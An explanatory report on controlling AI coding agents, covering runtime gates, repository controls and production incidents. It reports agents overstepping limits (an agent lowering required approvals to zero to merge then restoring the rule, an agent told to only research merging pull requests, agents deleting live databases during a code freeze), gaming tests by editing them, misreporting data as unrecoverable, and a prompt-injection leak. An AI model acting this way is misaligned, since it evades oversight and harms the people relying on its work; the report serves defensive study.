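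A company can also reduce copying by keeping its agent definitions in one place. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes how large customers can define custom agents in a central repository and apply them across the enterprise.

### Permissions and hooks

While the agent works, the coding tool can check the agent's calls as a runtime gate does. A permission rule allows or blocks a kind of call. A hook is a small program that the tool runs at a set point, such as before each command, and many hooks can block the call. With a hook, the retailer can stop the agent from editing the payment settings even if the model doesn't follow the instruction file.

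Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, reviewed ten coding products in September 2026 and found that most offer controls of this kind:

| Product | Controls in its documentation |
|---|---|
| OpenHands | Hooks that can block a tool or refuse to let the agent finish before tests pass |
| Codex | Sandbox, permission profiles, approvals, hooks, automatic review, limited internet access |
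| Claude Code | Read-only defaults or a classifier, sandbox, managed permissions, hooks, audit log |
| GitHub Copilot | Hooks that approve or deny tool calls, scan for secrets and create audit logs |
| Cursor and Windsurf | Hooks around commands, file access and prompts |
| Jules | A person approves the plan before the agent starts |
| Devin | Isolated sessions and a timeline of events |
| Cline | Approval rules for each tool, with conditions |
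| Aider | Edits recorded in the repository's history |

Three months earlier, Madatha had listed no runtime enforcement for Copilot, Codex or Windsurf. But Madatha looked at what each tool enforces through its configuration files, while Koch looked at each product as a whole. Madatha also warned that the file formats change quickly. Together, the reviews suggest that a company using Codex shouldn't expect AGENTS.md to restrict anything, and should set up the product's permissions and sandbox instead. Koch worked from vendors' documentation and didn't test how well the controls work.

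Like any gate that reads commands, a hook can miss what a script does. An agent might also be able to edit a hook stored in the repository, so the retailer should keep important hooks in settings the agent can't change.

#### GitLab's Allow, Ask and Deny

GitLab, a platform for hosting and building software, added its own runtime gate in version 19.1. Before that, according to GitLab, an agent that had approval to work on a project could use any of its tools without further review, including those that delete things. Owners can now give each tool one of three modes:

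- *Always Allow* runs the tool without asking.
- *Always Ask* pauses the agent and shows the user a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it.
- *Always Deny* hides the tool from the agent.

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* lists "allow" as the default for tools that read and "ask" for tools that write or delete. However, it also gives "Always Allow" as the default for any tool without a rule, which contradicts the "ask" default, so it is safer for an owner to set the mode of every risky tool explicitly. A project can make its group's rules stricter but can't loosen them. If the service that looks up the rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools.

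GitLab lists as a known issue that the three modes "have no effect" on agents in automated pipelines. A pipeline is a series of jobs, such as building and testing the software, that a program called a runner carries out on a server. GitLab's Duo Developer agent, which writes code, and its Duo Code Review agent both work there, and their access depends on the runner's permissions. GitLab's earlier documentation included these automated agents, which it calls flows, without mentioning the exception. An administrator reading it could have set a tool to "Always Deny" and wrongly assumed that no agent could use it.

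This gap matters more as agents work longer on their own. In GitLab 19.6, released in November 2026, a developer can type `/goal` in the chat to start a long task, such as fixing failing tests. KIberblick's *GitLab 19.6* (2026) reports that the Developer agent can then commit code, push it to the server and open merge requests (GitLab's term for pull requests) without asking at each step.

Coverage on developers' own computers is less clear. GitLab's documentation lists editor extensions as covered, but a rollout issue still open in early December describes enforcement in editors and on the command line as off by default. The whole feature is in beta, so these details may change. The retailer can check its own installation by setting a harmless tool to "Always Deny" and asking an agent to use it in the chat, an editor and a pipeline.

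GitLab has a separate set of modes for outside agents, such as Claude Code or Cursor, that connect through its MCP server. Until version 19.6, the outside program had to apply "Always Deny" itself, so a badly built program could ignore it. The server now enforces the rule for every program that connects. This feature is also in beta and is off by default on servers that customers run themselves. It covers only calls through the MCP server, so an agent that also has ordinary Git credentials could still push code with a terminal command.

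### The sandbox

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses any program inside it can reach, so it can contain the effects of a script that a hook didn't interpret correctly. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* describes a sandbox for agents in pipelines, which GitLab creates for one task and then removes. By default, the agent can reach only the GitLab server. At the retailer, a coding agent with these settings couldn't contact the payment system, whatever code it wrote.

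Developers often need to loosen those limits, for example to download a library. In GitLab, they do this in a file called `agent-config.yml`, which can also contain a script that prepares the environment. This script runs outside the sandbox and has access to login tokens that belong to whoever started the agent.

Someone could exploit this to gain a colleague's access. For example, a junior developer who can edit the configuration file could add a script line that sends the tokens elsewhere. When a senior colleague later starts an agent in the same project, the line runs with that colleague's credentials. GitLab recommends protecting the main branch and requiring trusted people to approve any change to the file. The sandbox's safety therefore depends partly on ordinary code review.

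The sandbox may also be missing. In earlier versions of GitLab, if a runner had no sandbox, the agent's job continued without one and GitLab only displayed a warning. Version 19.6 adds an option to stop the job instead, which KIberblick advises teams to turn on.

### A separate branch

The agent saves its work on a separate branch, so the retailer's main code stays the same until someone merges the change. The repository enforces this only if the agent's credentials don't allow writing to the main branch. An instruction to "always work on a branch" doesn't guarantee it.

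GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents in GitHub Actions, go further by giving the agent read-only access by default and having separate jobs with their own narrow permissions make the changes. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections don't cover workflows that give the agent direct write access or add custom jobs. Protection can therefore vary widely between repositories that use Agentic Workflows, so a security team has to read each workflow's configuration.

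Code on a branch can also have effects before anyone merges it. Many repositories automatically run the code in a new pull request to test it. If the test run has access to secret keys, unreviewed code may be able to use them.

GitHub has begun to separate the right to write code from the right to run such jobs. According to *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026), administrators can now control who and what may start a workflow. GitHub also scheduled default restrictions for 2 November on the `pull_request_target` trigger, which is risky because the workflow runs with the main repository's privileges even when the pull request comes from an outsider. The retailer could let its coding agent write to branches but require a person to start any job that uses a key.

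### Tests and security scans

When the agent opens a pull request, the platform runs the repository's tests on the proposed version. The refund function might have two tests. The first checks that it returns true when a customer with no earlier refunds asks for 300 dollars. The second checks that it returns false when a customer who has already had a 300 dollar refund asks for another 300. The agent's code passes both tests.

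Security scans look for known problems, such as a password in the code or a library with a published flaw. Some run before the pull request exists. Semgrep Guardian, one product in Koch's review, scans every file an agent writes and blocks vulnerable patterns, secrets and malicious libraries.

Some risks are specific to code from language models. Madatha cites research showing that models often recommend software packages that don't exist, and that attackers publish malicious packages under those names. A scan that only checks libraries against a list of published flaws could miss a newly uploaded malicious package. A list of approved packages would catch it, but developers would have to wait for someone to approve each new one.

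A failed test blocks the merge only if the repository requires that test to pass. Even then, an agent may be able to get past the test by changing it. If the second refund test fails, the agent can make it pass by correcting the function or by editing the test to expect true. The retailer can require a separate approval for changes to test files and to the workflow that runs them.

An agent that writes both the function and its tests in good faith is harder to deal with. If it has misunderstood the task, the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and they'll pass.

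### Who reviews the change?

A person then reads the diff, the list of lines the change adds and removes. Kainan and Hershman argue that review has traditionally relied on an author who stays available. If a human colleague had written the refund function, the reviewer could ask why it counts refunds per order instead of per customer. An agent's session ends, and a new session can only reconstruct the reason from the remaining records.

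The rules on who may approve a change are also designed for human authors. A team may forbid authors from approving their own work, so that at least two people are involved in every change. With GitLab's built-in agents, the merge request belongs to a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person. GitLab's *Foundational flows* warns that the person who started the agent can therefore approve and merge the result. A developer could ask the agent for a higher refund limit, then approve and merge the change alone.

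For a small repair this may be fine, since the developer is at least checking code that something else wrote. But a developer who asked for the wrong thing is unlikely to notice the mistake when reviewing the code. GitLab advises organisations that must comply with auditing or security standards to set suitable approval policies. The retailer should require a second person to approve any change to its payment code.

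Agents also don't reduce the time that review takes. Reviewers can suffer from approval fatigue, and the replay by Bindschaedler and colleagues suggests that reusing past decisions on identical changes would spare them very few reviews.

A second model can help by commenting on the code first. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, warn that the second model may just repeat the first one's conclusions if it starts from the same assumptions. Koch similarly argues that review by a fresh model can reduce bias but can't replace a reviewer from an independent part of the organisation. If the retailer's rules require an independent reviewer, an AI comment shouldn't count as the approval.

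#### A record of how the agent worked

A diff shows which lines changed but, according to Kainan and Hershman, not which model wrote them, which tools the model used, or whether injected text influenced it. Two sessions can produce the same three-line refund function, one after reading the retailer's policy and the other after following instructions in a malicious web page.

One proposal is to attach a signed record to each commit. Software would log every agent session, then create a record that names the commit, the coding tool, the person responsible, and the outcome of the work. The record can also contain a hash of each session log, so that a replaced log can be detected. A gate before deployment would refuse any commit without a valid record.

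The signature shows who produced the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is complete or true. The proposed format requires the name of a responsible person but makes reviewers' names optional, so a company that wants evidence of human review has to require that field itself. Kainan and Hershman, who work for JFrog, a seller of release management software, describe the design but report no results from its use.

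### Branch protection and the approved version

Branch protection makes tests and reviews binding by blocking the merge of a pull request until the required checks have passed and the required people have approved. The platform enforces this outside the agent, so the model cannot bypass it with a persuasive explanation.

But a pull request can change after someone approves it. Suppose a reviewer approves the refund function, and the agent then adds a commit that raises the limit to $5,000. Unless the approval applies only to the version the reviewer saw, the new limit can be merged under the old approval.

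Pang and colleagues describe the controls on coding agents used to develop MewDesign, a commercial AI design product. Five automated agents plan changes, write the code, review it, release it to a test environment, and update the records after a production release. They coordinate through records on GitHub instead of messaging each other. A person has to approve the plan and the exact version that goes to the test environment, and only people merge code and release it to production.

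Their system treats an approval as a receipt that an agent can use once. The receipt is valid only if:

1. a trusted person issued it;
2. it names the right pull request and environment;
3. its version matches the latest commit, called the head;
4. it covers the requested action;
5. nobody has used it before;
6. it hasn't expired or become invalid for another reason.

Test results follow the same rule as the third condition. If the head changes from *h* to *h*′, approvals and test results for *h* no longer count, even if only a comma changed. This means repeating some approvals and tests unnecessarily, but no model has to judge whether the new version is close enough to the old one.

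#### Five pull requests at MewDesign

Pang and colleagues examined 50 records from three days in July 2026, covering 26 issues and pull requests. Five pull requests reached the stage where the system locks an exact version for testing. Three went on to the test environment, where the team confirmed that the new version was running. The other two stopped before merge.

One of the three shows how strict the process is. The planning agent published its plan at 05:17. At 05:59 someone replied with the approval phrase and extra text, and the system didn't accept it. The exact phrase arrived at 08:03, and the coding agent started work. A person approved the exact version for testing at 13:52, and by 14:16 the team had evidence that it was running properly. The whole process took almost nine hours, including time spent waiting for people.

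Later that day, a review of the production version led to a new commit. The system cancelled the earlier approval and test evidence, and an agent prepared a replacement pull request. When the reviewing agent checked it at 15:56, the required tests showed as passed, but they had run against an earlier state of the code, so the agent stopped the process.

Pang and colleagues also state how firmly the system enforces each rule:

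| Rule | Enforcement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval applies to one version | Code compares the versions | The version could change just after the check |
| Agents stay within their task | Partly limited tools, partly written instructions | Some prohibitions rely on the model's compliance |
| Tests and running software match the version | Code reads the build and the live service | The data can be late or missing |
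| One agent works on an item at a time | The agents follow a locking convention | Two agents could still act at once |
| People control production | Agents have no automatic route | Someone could take over a human account |

So even in a carefully designed system, some rules are only instructions. The agents also write through a person's GitHub account, so the author's name on a comment doesn't show whether a person or an agent wrote it. If that account is on the list of trusted approvers, an agent might be able to issue an approval itself. Giving agents separate accounts would make the first condition for a receipt much more convincing.

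Five pull requests can show that the process is workable, but not how often it would fail. The study did not compare the process with another way of working, and nobody tried to bypass the controls. All four researchers work for MewDesign, and the system's main designer also carried out the analysis.

### Deployment

Merging adds the new refund function to the main code, and deployment puts it into use. Some companies deploy every merge automatically, so the merge is the last chance to stop a mistake. Others require a separate approval for deployment, and MewDesign doesn't let an approval for the test environment count for production.

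Koch recommends checking the authorisation again immediately before either step, because an approval can be genuine but out of date. Only the job that makes this check should have access to the deployment key, so that the coding agent can't skip the check.

A deployment request can succeed before the new version is running, as once happened at MewDesign. The system there now checks which version is live, whether the service is healthy, what its logs contain, and whether a simple automated test of what users would see passes. The retailer could similarly try two refunds on a test order after each release.

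### What a merged change guarantees

If nobody bypassed the controls, the retailer can conclude that the merged change passed the named checks and received the required review. This holds only if the checks and approvals applied to the merged version, and if the agent didn't weaken the checks in the same change.

Code can pass its tests and a review and still be wrong. The refund function passed both of its tests, and a reviewer might well approve three clear lines. But `order.refunds` may also include refunds that the bank rejected. Suppose a customer is owed 300 dollars and the first payment fails. When the retailer tries again, the function adds 300 and 300, gets 600, and blocks the refund. The tests didn't catch this because every refund in their sample data had succeeded.

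More tests would help, and a test with a failed payment would have caught this error. But amounts, dates, payment states and order histories can combine in far more ways than anyone can test. Security scans have a similar limit, since they mostly check for known kinds of mistakes.

The code can also do what the developer asked and still be wrong. Perhaps the retailer wanted to limit refunds per customer, but the developer wrote "per order" in the task. The agent, the tests and the reviewer may all follow the written task. A person can catch the mistake more easily by reviewing the plan before the agent writes any code, as Jules requires.

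Koch offers a more formal way to express what a check can establish. Each piece of evidence *e* comes from a source, such as a test program or a reviewer, and each source has a fixed list of properties that it can establish. The system accepts only the properties that appear both in the evidence and on that list:

TrustedProps(*e*) = properties(*e*) ∩ Cap(source(*e*))

Cap is the list for the source. A unit test can't establish that an authorised person approved the change, even if that claim appears in its report. A claim has enough support only when the accepted properties cover everything the claim requires and no relevant evidence contradicts it.

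Suppose the retailer requires three things before releasing a refund change: correct results on the agreed test cases, no known security flaws, and approval from the head of payments. Even with a thousand passing tests and a clean scan, the change still needs that approval. A passing run also doesn't cancel a failed one, so a developer can't rerun an unreliable test until it succeeds and then ignore the failures. Koch's scheme prevents people from reading too much into a passing result, but someone still has to choose the right requirements. The scheme is a design with reference code, and Koch doesn't claim that it works better in production.

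Merge rates measure how often people accept agents' code, not whether the code is correct. Pang and colleagues cite AIDev, a dataset with hundreds of thousands of agent-written pull requests from more than 100,000 public repositories. The share that maintainers merge would rise if the code improved, but also if reviewers became careless, and maintainers may reject correct code because they don't want the feature. A better study would follow merged changes for months and count how many needed repair or removal. Pang and colleagues also suggest measuring how often agents attempt actions outside their authority, how often a system rejects outdated test results, and how long it takes to get from a task to a verified result.

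## How do the guarantees of runtime gates and repository controls differ?

A runtime gate checks one action, such as a $750 refund to a particular customer, while repository controls check a version of the software that will handle refunds nobody has requested yet. Most of the other differences follow from this one.

| | Runtime gate | Repository controls |
|---|---|---|
| What they check | One tool call and its arguments | A proposed version of the files |
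| When | Immediately before the call runs | Before merge or deployment, often long before the code affects anyone |
| Evidence | The arguments, records the gate can look up, the session's history | The changed lines, test results, scans, the author's description |
| Time to decide | Milliseconds for a rule, minutes or hours for a person, while the customer waits | Hours or days, while the old version keeps running |
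| Undoing a mistake | Depends on the action, and may be impossible | Usually easy for the code, but not for what the code has already done |
| Who should hold the credential | The gate | The job that merges or deploys |
| Result of a wrong approval | Usually one wrong action | The same wrong decision in every case the code handles, until someone notices |

### One refund and one line of policy

The retailer can keep its gate's rules as a file in a repository. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a developer writes a refund limit in `refund_policy.cedar`, adds the file to the project and deploys it to the gateway.

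With a limit of 500 dollars in that file, the gate denies the refund agent's request to pay 750, and no money moves. Now suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up the refund settings, and the agent proposes this:

```diff
 permit (
   principal,
   action == Action::"issue_refund",
   resource
 ) when {
-  context.input.amount_usd <= 500
+  context.input.amount_usd <= 5000
 };
```

No refund call occurs during this work, so the refund gate has nothing to check. A gate on the coding agent's own calls would probably allow them all, because the agent's job is to edit files and open pull requests. Only tests or a reviewer can catch the extra zero.

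After the merge and deployment, the customer asks for 750 dollars again and the gate allows it. The gate is working correctly, and its log will record that the policy in force permitted the call. The runtime guarantee is therefore only as good as the controls on the file containing the rules.

A test can catch the change if it uses the right amounts. AWS's tutorial sets a limit of 1,000 dollars and tests it with a 500-dollar request that should pass and a 2,000-dollar request that should fail. If the retailer tested 300 and 10,000 dollars, both limits would produce the same results. Tests at 500 and 501 dollars would expose the new limit. An allowed test call runs the refund tool, so the retailer needs a copy that doesn't pay anyone.

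The comparison tool in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* would label the new file "more permissive" without relying on anyone to choose good amounts. AWS describes a similar check for permissions in its cloud accounts, which runs on every pull request and compares the new policy with a reference version. The retailer could run such a check on its refund rules. It would also flag an increase that the finance department had ordered, so a person still has to find out whether anyone authorised the 5,000.

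These checks protect the limit only if every change to it goes through the repository. According to Cedar's documentation, a policy change can take effect immediately. AWS's tutorial includes a command that creates a policy directly in the customer's account. Anyone who can run that command can raise the limit without a pull request, so the retailer should let only the deployment job run it.

A reviewer who wrongly approves the new limit might cost the retailer much more than the 750 dollars it would lose if a manager wrongly approved the single refund. If ten customers a day ask for 900 dollars they aren't owed, the retailer loses 9,000 dollars a day until someone notices. A second limit in the payment provider's settings, where the coding agent can't change it, would reduce that loss.

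### What the reviewer knows, and for how long it can wait

The refund manager decides about a real customer, and a good approval screen can show the order, the payment history and the complaint. The code reviewer has no real customer to look at but can test the code with as many invented ones as needed.

The changed line also shows a reviewer that 500 became 5,000, but not what limit was authorised, which may be written in a finance document or known only to a manager. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) asked two engineers at Bashi AI, a London startup whose code comes largely from agents, when their reviews had made a difference. Both said it was when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. One had run a new test five times and seen it fail three times, although the automatic run had passed. Two engineers are a tiny sample, and Manji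 is their manager, but their answers fit the refund example well.

Code reviewers can usually take longer than people who approve tool calls at runtime. Chung and Hassan (2026) report in *Collaborator or Assistant?* that pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent spent a median of three hours in review. Much of that may be waiting, but it still leaves time to run tests or ask a colleague. A manager who takes three hours to approve a refund keeps a customer waiting. Delays in code review can also cause harm. If a pull request fixes a function that pays some customers twice, the old function keeps paying them twice until the fix is live.

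Reviewers also lose the extra time when there are too many changes. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes each, 30,000 reviews would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people. According to Manji, Anthropic's engineers review the intent of a change instead of every line. That may be the only practical choice at this volume, but it makes a wrong digit in a rule easy to miss.

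### Undoing a refund and undoing a merge

Permission to take an action doesn't establish that anyone can reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, therefore sort tool calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. A call is restorable only if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has a full record of the earlier state.
2. Whoever made the call can put that state back without help from another person.
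3. No outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

A refund fails the second condition because the retailer needs the customer's or a bank's cooperation to get the money back. Refunds probably belong in "hard to recover".

A merge meets the conditions better, since the repository keeps the old version of every file. Branch protection can interfere with the second condition, because the correction may need someone's approval too. The third condition holds until deployment. Once customers have received refunds under the new limit, restoring the old file doesn't return the money.

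Applying the classes takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more cautious. A company should probably check the labels for its own tools before letting software rely on them.

Even undoing a change to a file can do damage if someone has edited the file since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a whole file erased a colleague's later edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which also considers the later version, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. In another test, where a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, going back one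 commit removed the colleague's work from the branch's history and left the agent's mistake in place. These were small, artificial examples, but they are a good reason to check what has changed before undoing anything.

The retailer can easily restore the correct refund limit, but it also has to find the refunds that the gate shouldn't have allowed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few systems can undo the consequences of a bad record, and even fewer can undo outside effects such as payments. One reason is that systems don't record which decisions depended on which information. If the gate's log includes the policy version, the retailer can list every refund above 500 dollars that the wrong version allowed.

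### Who holds the credential

For refunds, the gate should hold the payment key. The equivalent for code is permission to merge, which some products withhold from the agent. GitHub's cloud-hosted Copilot agent can push to only one branch, can't run Git commands directly, and can't approve or merge a pull request.

At Bashi AI, agents worked through the GitHub account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji examined the 263 merges into the main branch between 3 and 16 October 2026, excluding routine updates by a bot. All had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by Manji, who had made some of the decisions personally, left others to the agents, and kept no record of which were which.

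The account could also change the branch protection. Every such change that Manji found in the session transcripts came from an agent. A refund agent with similar access could raise its own limit before each payment.

If an agent acts through a person's account, the public record looks the same as if the person had acted, so published counts of automatic merges may be too low. Chung and Hassan found only 54 merges that automation had authorised, and put the share of autonomous merges at 0.07%.

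Companies can prevent this, but they usually have to choose to. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examined 15 mechanisms that can force a step, such as an approval, in agents' coding work. According to the vendors' documentation, 13 of them are mechanisms that customers can switch on or off, or may be allowed to bypass. For example, when a rule about who may write commits blocks GitHub's agent, GitHub suggests exempting the agent from the rule.

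### A clean pull request from a bad session

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a rounding error in the refund function. While looking for documentation, it opens a web page with hidden instructions and follows them, sending a database password from a settings file to an outside server. It then writes a correct three-line fix.

A pull request can correctly pass repository controls even if a password has already left the company. The tests, the scan and a careful reviewer check the code, which is good, and rejecting the change would not undo the leak.

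A repository may contain no record of what an agent did. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* warns that decisions made in a session with a local assistant are "untracked and lost to time unless committed". GitHub is promoting its cloud agent, but the point is valid and also applies to what an assistant reads or sends.

Only a control that operates during the session can stop the leak. A sandbox can block the outside server, and a gate can also take into account what the agent has read. Once an agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible and asks for approval unless the destination is on an approved list.

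One test of such a gate used recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing simulated office and customer-service tasks. In 29 successful attacks, the action that carried out the attack could be identified. The gate would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that requires approval only for calls that change something would have paused 18. The gate would have paused the other 11 because it treats a request for a web page as a possible leak, which is reasonable because a web address can itself contain stolen data.

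In 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, the gate's extra protection would have raised the number of approval requests only slightly, from 1,895 under the simpler rule to 1,904. Coding agents constantly read files and fetch web pages, so the gate would probably interrupt them more often. The recordings can't show whether a person would have refused the 29 actions.

Likewise, a clean log of tool calls doesn't show whether the code is sound. The session that raised the refund limit to 5,000 might not contain any calls that a gate should have blocked.

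### Command-time and target-state controls

Bindschaedler and colleagues divide existing controls similarly. Command-time controls, such as permission prompts and lists of allowed commands, decide whether the agent may run a command. Target-state controls, such as branch protection and approvals built into a workflow, protect the place where the result ends up.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' division doesn't quite match the one between runtime gates and repository controls. For instance, they count automated tests in the repository as command-time controls, although those tests examine a proposed state of the code. Their division is more useful for identifying what is missing from the records.

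A command-time control may log that a developer clicked "allow" when the agent tried to push its branch. Like other ordinary logs, this log doesn't preserve what the developer saw or which rules applied, and a later merge step can't check it. If the agent then changes the code, the approval stays in the log with no record of which version it applied to.

Branch protection can connect an approval to a particular set of changes. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, it doesn't preserve the evidence as the reviewer saw it, the version of the approval rules, or the path the work took before the merge.

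Events at Bashi AI show why the first two matter. One engineer approved two pull requests provided someone first fixed a wrong figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. On another day, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request, and restored the rule ten seconds later. GitHub's settings page shows only the current rule, and the company's plan didn't include access to the audit log through GitHub's API, so Manji had to reconstruct the change from the company's own log and the agents' transcripts.

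The path a change takes through the workflow matters when different changes need different reviewers. Suppose the retailer sends changes to refund limits to the finance team and all other changes to a developer. If the agent's workflow wrongly treats the new limit as a formatting change, a developer approves it. That approval satisfies branch protection, which requires only one and has no record that the change took the wrong route. GitHub can require particular people to approve changes to particular files. That would solve this simple case, but not one where the right reviewer depends on something other than which files changed.

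Bindschaedler and colleagues' guarded commits would record all three and check them again at the merge. They acknowledge that this adds little where a company's process already keeps equivalent records. Guarded commits also wouldn't reveal the stolen password unless the reviewer's evidence included a record of what the agent had sent.

### Is a merge just another tool call?

The whole comparison can look artificial, because an agent also merges code by calling a tool:

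```json
{
  "name": "merge_pull_request",
  "input": {
    "pull_request": 318,
    "expected_head": "9f3c2a7"
  }
}
```

A gate can hold this call as it holds a refund, and guarded commits are designed to do so. Koch applies the same final checks to installing software on a device and sending a circuit board to the factory.

This view is largely right, because a merge needs a gate that the agent can't avoid and a credential that the agent can't use on its own. Bashi AI learned this in August, when an agent instructed to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. In October, another agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds, before the tests on six of them had started. The company's rules allowed those merges, and the combined change later passed the normal checks before it entered the main code. But a company that wants tests before every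 merge needs a gate that covers every merge call.

Such a gate still can't evaluate the change from the call alone. The refund call contains the number 750, which a rule can compare with 500. The merge call contains a pull request number and the short name of a commit. Detecting that the commit raises a limit requires the results of tests, comparisons or a review. The gate can require these results for that exact commit, but something else has to produce them.

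The effects of a merge also come later. The retailer loses money only after it has deployed the new limit and a customer asks for too much, and the total loss depends on how many customers do so. This delay gives the company another chance to find the mistake. According to Manji, Anthropic now runs its automated tests after the merge and before deployment. At a company that deploys every merge automatically, the delay may be only minutes, which makes a merge much closer to an ordinary action on a live system.

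Code is also easier to test. The retailer can run the proposed rule on a thousand invented refunds and discard the results, but it can't make a trial payment to a real customer. The difference is one of degree. Some live actions can also be previewed, and running untrusted code can itself do harm, which is why GitHub by default requires a person's approval before running automated workflows on changes from its Copilot agent.

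Finally, a merge is usually easier to reverse than a tool call. Bindschaedler and colleagues call a merge an irreversible action, but later describe decisions about pull requests as "largely reversible". Both can be right, because a developer can restore the old code in minutes but can't make a published password secret again or take back a refund that the new code paid.

The retailer should therefore put a gate on the merge call and also review the change being merged. The gate could block any commit to the refund rules that the comparison tool labels "more permissive" until the head of finance has approved that exact version.

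## What happens when a coding agent can reach live systems?

Repository controls protect a live system only if every change to it has to pass through the repository. In three incidents between July 2025 and July 2026, a coding agent wiped a production database (the one real users depend on) with a command, so there was no pull request to review.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. The app was to be a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

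According to SaaStr, the agent could write directly to the production database. Lemkin's team hadn't realised that the preview version and the live app shared a database. Nobody approved the deletion. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings, but Replit had no means of enforcing a freeze, so the warnings were only text input to the model.

On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered. Gizmodo reports that he retrieved it himself, and The Stack notes that Replit's beginner's guide already described a rollback feature that covers database changes. After a loss like this, people should check the platform's documentation before believing the agent about what can be recovered.

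The deletion and the shared database are well established, but why the agent ran the command is not. The claim that it "panicked" when a query came back empty, repeated in many reports, comes from the agent itself, and a model's later account of its behaviour isn't a record of what produced the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a post-mortem, but the company doesn't seem to have published one. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to the agent having write access to production during a development task, which fits SaaStr's account.

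Within 72 hours, Masad announced separate databases for development and production, easier restoration, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change the development database but can access production data only through a read-only copy. When the developer publishes the app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes to the live database, but first flags any that could remove data and waits for approval.

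An agent can therefore still cause a loss of live data by removing a column in development, if the developer approves the change at publication. Renaming a column can also cause a loss, because Replit drops the old column's data unless the developer confirms that the change is a rename. But someone can now check the deletion and test it on a copy first. The arrangement covers databases that Replit manages, but it probably doesn't protect an outside production database if a developer has stored its password in the project.

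### Terraform and the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. On the night of 26 February 2026, he lost the production systems behind its course platform. In March he published a detailed timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes every resource on that list. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. The agent could change the production account. According to a later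 interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he had turned off its permission prompts.

The loss then took four steps:

1. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create them all again. He stopped it partway.
2. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. In the interview he adds that he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first.
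3. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across in an archive and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file, which he didn't notice.
4. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the cleanup. The state file now described the course platform, so the command deleted the platform.

Fortune (2026) identifies a setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause, but that mistake alone would have left only some duplicates to clean up.

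Grigorev's two accounts differ on the approval. In his post, he says he saw the proposal, found it logical and didn't stop it. In the interview, he recalls thinking "Let's nuke it", which Rootly counts as approval in its summary. In both accounts, he saw the command before it ran and thought it was harmless.

The database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers were gone, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. One table had held 1,943,200 rows. AWS had also deleted the automatic backups together with the database. Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and AWS's staff found a copy that he couldn't see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

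He then changed several things:

- The agent no longer runs Terraform commands or writes files there. It produces a plan, and he reviews the plan and runs the commands himself.
- Backups now also go to storage that neither the database nor Terraform controls.
- Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can be read.
- The state file is in shared storage instead of on one laptop.
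- Both Terraform and AWS now refuse to delete the database until someone turns the protection off.

The new site also got its own Terraform project. He kept a single AWS account because a second one seemed like too much work for one person.

### A command called "diff"

Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), recounts a similar loss that a developer reported on Reddit on 28 July 2026. The developer was reworking a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to its live database, hosted by Supabase. The agent had permission to run commands and to repair the database's structure and content by itself.

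The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, and ran a command of this kind, shortened here:

```
prisma migrate diff --shadow-database-url "<live database>"
```

The command can wipe a database, although its name suggests that it only compares two versions of one. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a "shadow database", a disposable one in which it replays the project's past changes. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, and the agent had supplied the live database's address for it.

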